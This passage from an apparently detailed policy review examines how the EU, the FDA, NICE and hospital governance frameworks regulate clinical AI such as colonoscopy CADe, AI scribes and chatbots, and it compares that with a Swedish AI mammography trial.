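The device reform is unfinished. In June 2026 several governments supported a single framework for AI devices, according to Paquiry's *EU member states support simplification of rules but are awaiting adjustments*. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that Parliament's health committee has since approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's proposal. The full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). Parliament and the Council must then agree on a text, so the AI Act's duties remain law for now, with a start date in 2028.

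MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* defends the single framework. The association, which represents device makers, argues that Parliament's approach would keep logging, human oversight and the other safeguards, but let the notified bodies that already assess devices check them. This argument is reasonable for makers but weaker for hospitals, because a notified body examines the product and its maker rather than the hospital. The hospital's duties to monitor the system and keep its logs are in the AI Act, most of which no longer applies directly to machinery. If lawmakers treat medical devices the same way, they will have to write these duties into device law to keep them.

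### United States

The FDA authorised the first CADe product, GI Genius, in 2021 and created a new category of moderate-risk device for it. Makers of later products can use a shorter route called 510(k) clearance, which requires them to show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

For devices that detect polyps, the FDA requires clinical tests of how well the device detects growths and separate tests of the software on its own. Makers must also measure any delay or loss of quality in the video and show that doctors can use the device correctly, but they don't have to show that it prevents cancer. FDA clearance is therefore good evidence that a product detects polyps, but it doesn't settle the dispute between the guideline panels.

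Normally a maker needs a new clearance before it changes a device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, the law has also let makers ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes in advance. The plan describes each intended change, how the maker will test it and what risks it might bring. A CADe maker could, for instance, plan to retrain its software on new recordings and release the update only if it passes a stated detection test. Once the FDA approved the plan, the maker could release an update that passed without going back to the agency, but it couldn't use the plan to give the device a new purpose.

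Such plans should bring improvements to patients sooner. They also allow a product to change several times under one clearance, which is another reason for hospitals to record the software version.

Some decision support is exempt from device regulation altogether. Under a 2016 law, software is not a device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic equipment.
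2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
3. It gives its recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, without relying mainly on the software.

CADe fails the first condition because it analyses video. A program that reads a colonoscopy report and displays the follow-up interval beside the relevant passage of the guideline could meet all four. The FDA used to consider software outside the exemption if it offered a single recommendation rather than a list of options. In January 2026 guidance, it said it did not intend to enforce device rules against such software where only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

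The fourth condition is hard to apply to an LLM. A chatbot for doctors can cite the papers behind an answer, but the doctor can't see how the model weighed them. The exemption also assumes that doctors will check the answer, but the clinicians in the Kenyan trial often handled the LLM's advice badly.

Since January 2025, a separate federal transparency rule has required companies that sell certified electronic health records to show users certain facts about the predictive tools they supply, including the training data, the intended use and any outside validation. This would help a hospital judge a built-in risk score, but the rule doesn't cover a chatbot in a separate browser window. In December 2025 the health department proposed to drop these requirements. They remain in force unless the department issues a final rule removing them, so a hospital that relies on the information should check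 whether it has done so.

American hospitals have fewer duties specific to AI. They must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. Under a federal anti-discrimination rule that took effect in May 2025, they must also make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination resulting from the use of decision support tools. Neither rule requires a hospital to log when computer-aided detection (CADe) was on. A missed adenoma is unlikely to lead to an incident report, since nobody knows about it at the time.

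### England: conditional approval of CADe

NICE's March 2026 guidance (HTG773) addresses whether the NHS should pay for the tools, which a device approval does not. NHS hospitals can use CADDIE, CAD EYE, ENDO-AID, EndoScreener, GI Genius and MAGENTIQ-COLO until 2030 while the companies collect evidence.

Most of NICE's conditions apply to the companies. Each product needs regulatory approval and must pass NHS England's assessment of digital products. The companies must confirm that they have agreements to collect the evidence and must find the money to do so. NICE will check progress every year. It will withdraw the guidance if the companies fail to meet its monitoring conditions, according to its *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies*.

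Hospitals pay for the tools from their ordinary budgets. NICE expects them to have a governance structure that reviews, authorises and monitors new devices, and to report any harm to the national regulator. The guidance doesn't require hospitals to buy CADe, and it doesn't specify what a log should contain.

NICE left out four other CADe products. It was too uncertain whether Argus, Discovery and EMIS raised the ADR at all, and ENDOANGEL had no cost data.

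CADDIE was missing from the draft for the same reason as ENDOANGEL. Its maker, Odin Vision, supplied the prices during the consultation, as NICE's *Draft Guidance Collated Comments* records. NICE's reviewers reran their cost model and found a small saving and a very small health gain, similar to the results for the other products. The committee then added CADDIE as the sixth tool.

The prices come from NICE's *Resource impact summary report* (2026). The last column adds up the listed charges over the four years of the guidance.

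| Product | List price | Listed charges over four years |
|---|---|---|
| CADDIE | £9,028, plus £7,126 a year for subscription and maintenance | about £37,500 |
| EndoScreener | £9,750 a year, waived after four years | £39,000 |
| ENDO-AID | £29,916, plus £3,189 a year from the second year | about £39,500 |
| GI Genius | £29,000, or £1,500 a month | £29,000 or £72,000 |
| MAGENTIQ-COLO | €30,000, or €1,000 a month | €30,000 or €48,000 |
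| CAD EYE | Confidential | Unknown |

These totals are only a rough guide. ENDO-AID's price includes value added tax while most of the others exclude it, the two purchase prices at the bottom leave out some or all maintenance, and hospitals can negotiate. A unit that cost £39,000 and assisted 1,000 colonoscopies a year would add about £10 to the cost of each. After 20 months, renting GI Genius costs more than buying it.

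NICE advises hospitals that its recommendation may change after four years, but CADDIE's price assumes a five-year contract. A hospital that signed one in December 2026 would keep paying for more than a year after the evidence period ends.

In NICE's cost model, all nine products came out as good value, but the probability of this was only about 50% at the price NICE normally pays for a year of healthy life. Finding more small polyps would lead to extra follow-up colonoscopies, and the model left some of these out. Some committee members thought minor changes to the assumptions could reverse the result.

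### What the English data may show by 2030

The draft plan from NICE lists the data that a study should collect:

- the patient's age, sex and ethnicity
- the ADR, by type and size of adenoma
- the number of growths removed, and of growths the doctor couldn't remove
- the share of patients sent for surveillance
- the share who later develop colorectal cancer

The Joint Advisory Group for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy, which accredits British endoscopy units, criticised the adenoma detection rate (ADR) for counting only the first adenoma. NICE then added the number of adenomas per colonoscopy as a measure.

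Most of this is practical, and the surveillance figures would show how much of a burden CADe creates in real clinics. The cancer figures are much less likely to give a clear answer by 2030. In the simulation behind the European guidelines, the ten-year incidence of cancer after a colonoscopy fell from 34 to 23 per 10,000 people. If 30% of those cancers appeared in the first three years, the rates for that period would be 10.2 and 6.9 per 10,000. Detecting that difference would take about 123,000 patients in each group, all followed for three years, according to the formula used earlier for trial sizes.

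England has 173 registered adult endoscopy services, so each would have to contribute about 1,400 patients, nearly all in the first year. That would be difficult even for one product, and NICE must assess six. NICE may well have to decide in 2030 with better data on large adenomas and surveillance but no firm result on cancer.

### The English limits on CADx and on some patients

Four of the six approved products, including GI Genius, can also offer CADx, which NICE allows only in research because the evidence for it is weaker. An NHS hospital may therefore own a unit with a function it can't use routinely. Such a hospital needs a record of which functions were switched on to show that it followed the guidance.

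The approval also excludes people with inflammatory bowel disease or Lynch syndrome, even for detection. Most trials left them out, and their bowels or polyps may look different from those in the training data. The endoscopy advisory group agreed with excluding inflammatory bowel disease but objected to excluding Lynch syndrome, because Lynch polyps look much like other polyps. NICE replied that only two studies had focused on these patients. Its caution seems right, since the Lynch syndrome trial at expert centres found no clear gain from CADe.

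NICE's leaflet for patients is less careful. It says the software may find polyps the doctor would have missed, and that the NHS may ask to collect details of the patient's treatment. It does not mention that finding more small polyps can lead to more follow-up colonoscopies, the burden that led the BMJ panel to advise against routine use. A patient who read only the leaflet couldn't weigh the choice as the guideline panels intended.

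### AI scribes in England

NHS England issued national guidance on AI scribes in April 2025. A tool that only turns speech into text is probably not a medical device, but one that uses generative AI to summarise the consultation probably is. The maker of a summarising tool should register it with the medicines and devices regulator as at least class I, the lowest class. The maker must also prepare a clinical safety file and pass the same NHS digital assessment as CADe.

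The hospital or general practice must assess the clinical risks of using the scribe in its own setting, carry out a data protection assessment and train its staff. Clinicians must check each note before it enters the record. These duties come closer to the definition of institutional use than anything the NHS asks of a hospital that installs CADe.

The requirements are weakest on evidence that the notes are accurate. Makers of class I devices generally self-certify that their products meet the rules, and the register of scribe suppliers that NHS England opened in January 2026 also relies on self-certification. Clinicians can therefore use a scribe in consultations without any outside body having tested its notes. Hyperscribe's scores rose by 11 points with one update, so a supplier's declaration about an earlier version would be weak evidence about the current one. A hospital that wants to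 know how good the notes are will have to test them itself.

### Where a private chatbot falls

Each of these approvals covers a particular product for the purpose its maker has stated. The maker of a general chatbot normally doesn't state a medical purpose, so the chatbot isn't a medical device and nobody has to submit clinical evidence for it. It doesn't become an approved device when a gastroenterologist uses it to choose a treatment.

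The AI Act has a wider reach on paper. Its definition of a deployer, which Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* reproduces, excludes only people using AI in "a personal non-professional activity". A doctor who asks a chatbot about a patient is working, even on a private phone, so may count as a deployer. But the duties on oversight, monitoring and logs apply only to high-risk systems, and a general chatbot is not normally one of them. A hospital that turned a general model into a diagnostic tool, however, could take on the maker's duties.

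Other laws still apply. European data protection law and the American health privacy law limit what a doctor may type into a public chatbot, and a doctor who harms a patient by following its bad advice can be liable for negligence. None of these laws requires anyone to validate the chatbot's answers or record them in the patient's file.

The AI Act will therefore do little about the chatbot use that Crespo and colleagues believe they found in Spain. After 2028, a Spanish hospital may have to monitor its CADe units and keep their logs, but those duties won't cover the chatbots its doctors consult. Only a rule from the hospital or a professional body is likely to change that soon.

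### Whether more regulation would delay useful tools

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems. On this view, the July amendment was largely cosmetic and only gave the EU more time. Makers still face the same requirements, which apply two years after the Act's general start date, and most of the standards are missing.

Medtronic wanted a full recommendation for GI Genius and warned that NICE's approach "risks avoidably delaying patient benefit". NICE replied that GI Genius had more trials behind it, but that these didn't establish whether patients get fewer cancers.

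The general case against regulation is strongest for small companies and for improvements to existing products. Certification by a notified body costs a start-up proportionally more than it costs Medtronic. An exemption that ends when the design changes could also keep an older, worse version on sale. If the software does prevent cancers, regulatory delays harm patients.

TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, opposes taking devices out of the AI Act. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), it questions whether lawmakers can call for AI tests while deleting the AI rules. Its members have an interest in more testing, just as Medtronic has an interest in less.

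So far, these particular rules have added to CADe makers' expenses and work more than they have kept patients waiting, though the duties due in 2028 could be heavier. European hospitals have been able to buy CADe products for years, and the AI Act's high-risk duties have not yet applied to any of them. NICE's conditions allow the NHS to use GI Genius while data are collected. CADDIE, which was left out of the draft, was included once its maker supplied a price list.

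A harder objection to answer is that almost all of these rules add to the cost of tools that hospitals supply, while hardly any affect the chatbot on a doctor's phone. If approved tools arrive more slowly or become more expensive, more doctors may turn to unapproved ones. Regulators could reduce that risk by requiring less paperwork before a tool is installed and better records afterwards, such as a log of when computer-aided detection (CADe) was on.

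## How hospitals and medical societies govern clinical AI

The law leaves hospitals to make most of the decisions about how a CADe unit is introduced into an endoscopy room and who monitors it afterwards. Some American health systems (groups of hospitals and clinics under one management) have written detailed procedures for this. Wells, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) developed one set, FAIR-AI, for a large system in the south-east and Midwest, and describe it in *A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence (FAIR-AI)*. They interviewed 23 people, including five patients, then worked out the rules with 33 specialists in law, ethics, security, data science and clinical care.

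*The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* is broader guidance issued jointly by the Joint Commission, which sets standards for American healthcare organisations, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit founded by clinicians.

### A CADe purchase from request to retirement

The table combines the two frameworks into steps for the head of an endoscopy department who wants to buy a CADe system. The first six steps mainly follow FAIR-AI, and incident reporting follows the joint guidance.

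| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | The department describes the problem, the intended use, the benefits, the worst case, the evidence and any FDA clearance | The tool's owner, here the head of endoscopy |
| Risk rating | Reviewers answer a short list of questions, then a longer one if any answer raises concern | Data scientists and the owner |
| Local validation | The hospital tests the system itself or accepts outside evidence | Data scientists and the owner |
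| Approval | The hospital goes ahead, runs a pilot or refuses | The AI governance committee if the risk is high, then security and finance staff |
| Training | Endoscopists and nurses learn what the system does and what it misses | Data scientists and the owner |
| Monitoring | The owner regularly confirms that the system still works as intended | The owner |
| Incident reporting | Staff report harm and near misses, and the hospital shares them without names | A designated safety lead |
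| Withdrawal | The hospital switches the system off | Neither framework says |

FAIR-AI excludes physical medical devices that contain AI, because the FDA already regulates them. A hospital that adopted it unchanged might never put its CADe unit through these steps, though it would review a program that suggests billing codes. But the FDA doesn't check whether a particular department has trained its doctors or whether it records when the software is on. Wells and colleagues expect hospitals to adapt the exclusions, and an endoscopy department should drop this one.

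### Rating the risk

FAIR-AI's quick screen has ten questions, and a tool counts as low risk only if it passes all of them. CADe would fail at least the question about whether the tool supports the diagnosis, treatment or prevention of disease, and probably also the one about whether users can easily understand how the software reached its output.

The reviewers would then answer 16 more detailed questions, and a single high-risk answer makes the whole tool high risk. FDA clearance for the intended use counts in CADe's favour. Another question is whether there is substantial evidence that the benefits outweigh the risks, and both "no" and "uncertain" count as high risk. It would be hard for a reviewer to answer "yes", because three guideline panels have reviewed the trials and made three different recommendations.

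CADe, which has been tested in more than 40 randomised trials, could therefore get the same high rating as a chatbot that has been tested in none. A high rating only sends the decision to the committee, which can approve the system, limit it to a pilot, or refuse it if the risk to the organisation is intolerable. The decision on CADe depends on how much weight to give extra follow-up colonoscopies, and a committee that includes clinicians, lawyers and ethicists is a sensible group to judge that.

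### Local validation and approval

Under FAIR-AI, reviewers can skip local validation if the outside evidence is strong enough or if the hospital closely resembles the places where developers tested the tool. Wells and colleagues give radiology imaging as an example. The case for treating colonoscopy video the same way is weak, because the gain in adenoma detection rate (ADR) varied widely between trials of computer-aided detection (CADe).

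*Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026) found that many published frameworks recommend a "shadow" phase, in which the software runs without affecting care. For CADe, a hospital could run the software on its own recorded colonoscopies and count how many of the removed polyps it marks. That would quickly show if the software works poorly with the hospital's cameras.

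A shadow phase can't show whether doctors find more adenomas with the software's help. The formula used earlier for trial sizes gives an idea of what that would take. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in ADR from 36.7% to 41.7%, a hospital needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.367 × 0.633 + 0.417 × 0.583] ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,490

That means 1,490 colonoscopies with CADe and 1,490 without, or about three years' work for a unit that performs 1,000 a year. The committee will have to decide on CADe long before the hospital has its own proof of a benefit, so it is more realistic to approve it on condition that the department keeps collecting the data.

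### Monitoring, incidents and withdrawal

Once a tool is in use under FAIR-AI, its owner regularly signs a statement that the tool is still being used for the approved purpose, that the data and working practices haven't changed much, that the tool is delivering the expected benefit, and that no new risks or regulatory concerns have come up. Owners must report on specific measures only if the original review identified a specific risk.

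This arrangement is weak because the head of endoscopy, who asked for the computer-aided detection (CADe) unit, also certifies that it works. A committee could reduce this problem by asking for a few details with each certification, such as the adenoma detection rate with and without the software, the share of patients sent for early follow-up, and the software version.

Guidance from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI puts more emphasis on updates. It advises hospitals to check tools more often if they inform clinical decisions, and to have suppliers tell them about changes that might require an extra check. It also recommends using existing quality and safety teams where possible, which would save a good deal of work for an endoscopy unit that already tracks its adenoma detection rate (ADR).

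Under the same guidance, staff should report AI problems as they would any other threat to patient safety, and hospitals should voluntarily share anonymised details with an independent body. In August 2026, ECRI, a patient safety organisation, gave American hospitals one such channel by opening its reporting network to AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Sharing is especially useful for CADe because one hospital may dismiss a sudden rise in false alarms as a local fault, while ten reports after the same update would point to the software.

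Neither framework sets a level of performance at which a hospital must withdraw a tool. A department could fill this gap at the approval stage by agreeing to switch CADe off in any of these cases:

- an update marks fewer polyps than the previous version on the hospital's stored videos
- the ADR is no higher with the software than without it after an agreed number of colonoscopies
- the product loses its regulatory approval
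- doctors' unaided detection falls by more than an agreed amount

It is easier to agree on such limits before the department has paid for the system and grown used to it.

### How the frameworks compare

Hussein and colleagues reviewed frameworks published between 2019 and 2024. Their abstract gives the number as 35, but their results and table cover 29. They sorted the recommendations into seven areas: organisation, defining the problem, developing the algorithm, outside testing of a product, the hospital's own validation, deployment and monitoring. Only six of the 29 documents deal with outside testing, although a hospital that buys CADe rather than building it depends heavily on such testing.

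Duke University Health System in North Carolina runs one of the few programmes in the review with a published record of use. Its models must pass a series of checkpoints during development and deployment, and can be stopped at any of them. By 2022 the programme covered 52 models. A well-resourced health system can evidently review many models, but the number reviewed doesn't show whether patients benefited.

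Hussein and colleagues used the frameworks to build a five-level scale, the Healthcare AI Governance Readiness Assessment (HAIRA). At level 1, a small practice buys only approved commercial products, relies on the supplier's claims and reacts when users complain. Level 2 adds a basic committee, written criteria for choosing products and regular reviews, and is the suggested minimum for any organisation that uses AI. Level 3, the target for community and regional hospitals, requires them to validate tools themselves. Levels 4 and 5 are meant for large academic centres that develop their own AI.

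The lowest score in any area sets the overall level. An endoscopy unit with a good committee and careful validation stays at level 2 if it has no live monitoring. This rule is better than averaging, because a strong committee can't make up for missing data on whether the software works. Hospitals can score departments separately, so endoscopy might be at level 2 while radiology is at level 4.

| | Joint Commission and CHAI | FAIR-AI | HAIRA level 3 |
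|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A governance group with technical, clinical and safety expertise, which keeps the board informed | The owner and data scientists, or a committee for high-risk tools | A named committee with the power to decide |
| Evidence before use | The supplier's account of its testing, plus checks on local data | Evidence that benefits outweigh risks, and local validation unless outside evidence is strong enough | The hospital's own validation, including tests for bias |
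| What the hospital monitors | Performance, outcomes, errors and bias | Purpose, data, benefits and new risks | Defined measures, with a route for reporting incidents |
| What triggers withdrawal | Not stated | Not stated | Thresholds for intervention, with no values given |

All three would make a named person or group responsible for CADe, and many departments may not have one. There is much less evidence that any of them improves care. Hussein and colleagues acknowledge that few frameworks have had any real test, and propose randomised trials of governance itself. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, a separate review of 19 frameworks, found their quality and practicality largely lacking.

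### Certification of hospitals

In June 2026 the Joint Commission began offering a voluntary certificate based on its guidance. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* lists five areas the certificate covers: governance, data management, reducing risk and bias, monitoring, and education and transparency. The Joint Commission doesn't certify individual tools. A hospital could therefore hold the certificate while using a CADe product that does little for its patients, as long as it had a sound process for detecting the lack of benefit.

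Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a network in New Jersey, announced in July that it was the first to earn the certificate. The announcement describes a governance structure, regular monitoring and training for each role, but doesn't say how many tools the network has reviewed, rejected or withdrawn, which would better indicate whether its committee has any effect.

The certificate could still become influential. When it partnered with CHAI, the Joint Commission (2025) said it would bring AI guidance to more than 80% of American healthcare organisations and programmes. Hospitals that already deal with the Joint Commission may find it easier to add an AI review than to bring in a new inspector.

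### What gastroenterology societies offer

The American College of Gastroenterology's consensus statement is the broadest set of recommendations on AI from a gastroenterology society. Gross and colleagues used a modified Delphi process, in which experts rate draft statements, revise those that fail and vote again. Thirty-two experts and 12 industry partners reviewed the literature on endoscopy, practice management, training, bowel and liver disease, and ethics. A statement passed if at least 70% agreed. Of the 43 statements, 40 passed in the first round and the other three in the second.

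Such quick agreement suggests that the statements mostly avoid the questions that divide the specialty. The group agreed that CADe improves detection in controlled studies, that results in practice are mixed, and that data on later cancers are insufficient. People on either side of the guideline dispute could accept all three points. ESGE voted 13 to 6 for CADe, a 68% majority that would have narrowly missed the American threshold for agreement.

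The 12 industry partners also made up more than a quarter of the 44-member group. If all members voted, a statement needed 31 votes to pass, so one that every partner supported needed only 19 of the 32 experts. Company staff know how the products work, but a hospital should be more cautious about statements that affect sales.

Three of the recommendations directly concern hospital governance. One calls for chain-of-custody protection of data, which for CADe should cover any recordings that the manufacturer's service staff handle. The Joint Commission and CHAI guidance includes terms that hospitals can put in supplier contracts, such as limits on how the supplier may use the data, a ban on re-identifying patients, and the hospital's right to audit the supplier.

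Another recommendation is that trainees follow a structured AI curriculum but remain able to perform procedures independently. *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) reports a warning from the president of academic delivery at Banner Health, an American health system, that AI may be quietly eroding clinical skills. It also reports that Banner scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees. An endoscopy training programme could require trainees to perform a minimum number of colonoscopies without computer-aided detection (CADe) before they qualify.

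The third recommendation is for specialty societies to oversee AI, much as Crespo and colleagues propose for Spain.

### Whether societies can audit or only advise

At present, gastroenterology societies mostly advise. They can publish guidelines, run courses and set a curriculum, but they have no right to inspect a hospital's CADe logs unless the hospital agrees or a regulator or insurer requires it.

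Accreditation is one way to get that agreement, and American radiologists have moved first. In December 2026 the American College of Radiology launched an accreditation programme for departments that use AI, according to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026). *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities* (Jeffries, 2026) reports that the programme will assess governance, deployment and monitoring, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027.

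Endoscopy already has some of the structures needed to govern AI. In Britain, the Joint Advisory Group could ask each unit it accredits to say who is responsible for its CADe system and to show its detection rates with and without the software. A hospital like the one in Melbourne, which had no record of when CADe was on, could not provide those rates. It would therefore help if societies agreed on what units should record before deciding how to inspect them.

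Voluntary accreditation also tends to attract hospitals that are already well run. A department with no AI policy and no one responsible for its AI tools has little reason to apply, unless it stands to lose patients or money by not applying.

### How many hospitals check their AI

Most American hospitals use predictive models, but only about two-thirds of these hospitals test the models for accuracy and half test them for bias, according to figures that Hussein and colleagues cite.

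These figures are only a rough guide to gastroenterology. Predictive models are typically risk scores in the electronic record, so the figures do not measure how many hospitals check a CADe unit or a chatbot. A hospital can also report that it tests for accuracy even if it ran only one small check at installation.

Hospital size probably matters a great deal. Hussein and colleagues don't break down the figures by size, but they point out that many regional and community systems have no data scientists, only analysts who produce routine quality reports. Some outsource much of their IT, including the patient record. Level 3 on their scale requires a data science team, a central data store and staff dedicated to AI, so a small hospital could be unable to reach it despite good intentions.

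Large hospitals have staffing gaps too. Hussein and colleagues cite a study of predictive analytics programmes in large hospital systems. Most programmes involved data scientists and doctors, but only half had experts in clinical informatics or IT, and few had managers who run clinical operations. A programme staffed this way may test a model well but fail to notice that endoscopists have stopped using it.

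Generative AI is spreading before this work is finished. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate that nearly one-third of American hospitals have built it into their electronic records.

### Whether governance costs too much

Critics of governance programmes say that small clinics can't afford them and that they delay useful tools. Some of the people Wells and colleagues interviewed in their own health system also feared that a bureaucratic review would cause delays and leave the system behind its competitors.

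There is little published data on what governance costs. Wells and colleagues say their process takes significant time and resources, but they give no figures for either. The best estimate for a single tool comes from the makers of Hyperscribe. Shah and colleagues spent about $25,000 on computing to test seven versions of the scribe, in addition to 919 hours of clinicians' time. Their cost per scoring guide implies a rate of about $100 an hour:

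919 × $100 + $25,000 ≈ $117,000

No small clinic could spend that much on one product. Most evaluations would cost less, though, because the company was building a test for 35 specialties from scratch. Computer-aided detection (CADe) costs much less to check, since endoscopy units already record how many adenomas they find and the laboratory confirms which polyps are adenomas.

Small organisations face problems besides money. CHCANYS, an association of community health centres in New York State, lists limited IT, stretched compliance teams, staff turnover and weak bargaining power with suppliers among the centres' obstacles. Weak bargaining power undermines a common reply to critics, that suppliers should do the validation and monitoring. The Joint Commission and CHAI guidance advises hospitals to ask whether a supplier will validate its tool on a sample of local patients, and to settle in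 the contract who will monitor it. A clinic that buys one CADe unit probably can't insist on those terms the way a large health system can.

Lighter review for low-risk tools is a better answer to the complaint about delay. Since Wells and colleagues introduced FAIR-AI, about half of the tools have passed the quick screen and needed no detailed review. But most of the time saved will be on office software, and a CADe system or a chatbot that advises on treatment would still need the full review.

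For clinical tools, sharing the work of evaluation is more promising. Three units that each perform 1,000 colonoscopies a year could pool their data and detect a five-point rise in adenoma detection rate in one year instead of three. Each would still have to check that the software works with its own equipment, but that is a much smaller job. In August 2026, twelve American health systems formed a group to share evidence and lessons on diagnostic AI (*Healthcare Systems, Aidoc Create Diagnostic AI Consortium*, Imaging Technology News, 2026). Their partner, Aidoc, sells such software, and its customers may not evaluate it very critically. Wells and colleagues warn that relying on other people's evaluations can introduce bias and conflicts of interest.

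Small organisations can also get help with the paperwork. CHAI has published adaptable playbooks, and CHCANYS describes the accompanying worksheets and checklists as free and ready to use. Joint Commission leaders say their certificate can work for small rural clinics as well as major systems (Olsen, 2026, *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?*). At launch, however, the certification programme was for hospitals and health systems, which seems to exclude independent endoscopy centres.

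The harm from delay depends on the tool. If a unit that performs 1,000 screening colonoscopies a year spent six months reviewing CADe, 500 patients would have their examination without it. The simulation behind the guidelines implies these effects over ten years:

- cancers not prevented: 500 × 11 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 0.6
- people spared extra surveillance: 500 × 635 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 32

The first number could also be zero, so taking six months to decide carefully is reasonable, particularly if the department uses the time to set up a record of when the software is on.

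A six-month review of a hospital chatbot is harder to defend because many doctors will keep using their personal accounts in the meantime. A committee could instead quickly approve a hospital account for a few uses, such as looking up guidelines, log the questions and answers, and use the log to decide what to allow next.

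## How radiology, dermatology and ophthalmology compare

Unlike gastroenterology, radiology has a large trial that counted cancers after AI-supported screening and a national registry that tracks AI tools after hospitals install them. The examples from dermatology and ophthalmology are narrower but more radical, since some of their software can reach a decision before a doctor has looked at the case.

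### The Swedish mammography trial

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram (a breast X-ray), which takes a great deal of their time. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, tested whether software could do part of that work. They randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, the software sorted the mammograms by risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk ones and two read the high-risk ones, with suspicious spots highlighted.

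The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screen and before the next one is due.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

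The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (ecancer, 2026) nevertheless presents the difference as an effect of the software. By the trial-size formula used earlier, a trial would need nearly 590,000 women in each group to show that a 12% reduction is real.

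Gommers and colleagues asked an easier question, whether AI-supported reading was acceptably close to double reading. They decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, and the result fell just inside that limit. An interim analysis found that the software cut the number of readings by 44%, whereas CADe makes a colonoscopy slightly longer and leads to follow-up for more patients. Because mammography AI saves work, a hospital can justify using it even if it only matches double reading at detecting cancer.

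The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% was significant, but it is less impressive than it looks. Each percentage is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. If AI had prevented no interval cancers at all, the figure would still have risen:

338 ÷ (338 + 93) = 78.4%

Most of the improvement therefore comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, since only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Doctors diagnosed 420 women in the AI group and 355 in the other, although randomisation should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers at the start. Chance may explain part of the gap. The rest must be cancers that would have come to light more than two years later, or never. The proportion found at screening rose for invasive cancers but not for non-invasive ones, which makes overdiagnosis a less likely explanation. The next screening rounds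 should help to settle whether AI is finding cancers earlier, because if it is, those rounds should find fewer.

The result also comes from testing only one product, which Hall (2026) identifies as Transpara version 1.7.0 in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact in Reducing Interval Cancer Rates*. The full results came out nearly five years after the first women joined. The trial used one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told ecancer that health services should introduce such tools cautiously and keep monitoring them.

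Radiology as a whole has less evidence than this. *ECR: Radiologists discuss evidence for, societal impact of radiology AI* (Carey, 2026) reports that the German radiologist Daniel Pinto dos Santos expects small retrospective studies with varied outcomes to continue until public bodies pay for larger ones. Gastroenterology does better in one respect, with more than 40 randomised trials of CADe, an unusually large number for any medical AI.

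### Why breast screening can count later cancers

Researchers studying CADe in colonoscopy count adenomas because the cancers they hope to prevent would take years to appear. Mammography looks for cancer itself, so a missed cancer can show up soon. In the Swedish trial, about 18 in 10,000 women in the control group had an interval cancer, one diagnosed between screenings, within two years. The simulation behind the colonoscopy guidelines estimated 34 later colorectal cancers per 10,000 people over ten years.

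An organised screening programme also has a record of whom it has examined and when they are due back. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* notes that most eligible Swedish women are invited every 18 months to two years, which gives researchers a set period in which to count cancers found between screenings. Where a country registers every cancer, they can match the list of screened women to the register and find cancers diagnosed at other hospitals. A colonoscopy unit that sees patients with symptoms, patients in follow-up and people screened once a decade has no such schedule, and may never hear about a cancer found elsewhere.

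Radiologists can also re-examine the previous mammogram when a cancer appears. According to estimates cited by ecancer, they could have spotted 20–30% of interval cancers on that earlier image. Dutch researchers studying cancers found after colonoscopy had to infer the likely cause from the records, and could say only that the endoscopist had possibly missed a lesion.

Colonoscopy can also be measured through screening programmes and registries, as the ACCEPT trial of CADe is doing. But the trial will need ten years to reach an answer that breast screening could approach in two, and even the Swedish breast screening trial did not measure deaths.

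### How radiologists use AI

Radiologists adopted AI earlier than most specialists, but the evidence on how many use it is weak. In *Impact of AI on radiology*, Zanardo, Visser and colleagues (2024) surveyed members of the European Society of Radiology between January and March 2024. About 28,000 people were invited and 572 (2%) replied. Of those who replied, 48% used AI in clinical practice and another 25% planned to. With so few replies, the true share of users among those invited could in principle be anywhere from 1% to 99%, so the survey can't show whether radiologists use AI more than the Spanish gastroenterologists do.

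*Conditional Acceptance and the Optimism–Knowledge Gap* summarises a smaller Italian survey of 232 radiologists in Lombardy, in which 36.2% said they used AI daily, 38.8% said they did not, and the rest were uncertain. Some of the uncertain radiologists may work with AI software that runs in the background of other equipment, which would make self-reported use even less reliable than it is for chatbots.

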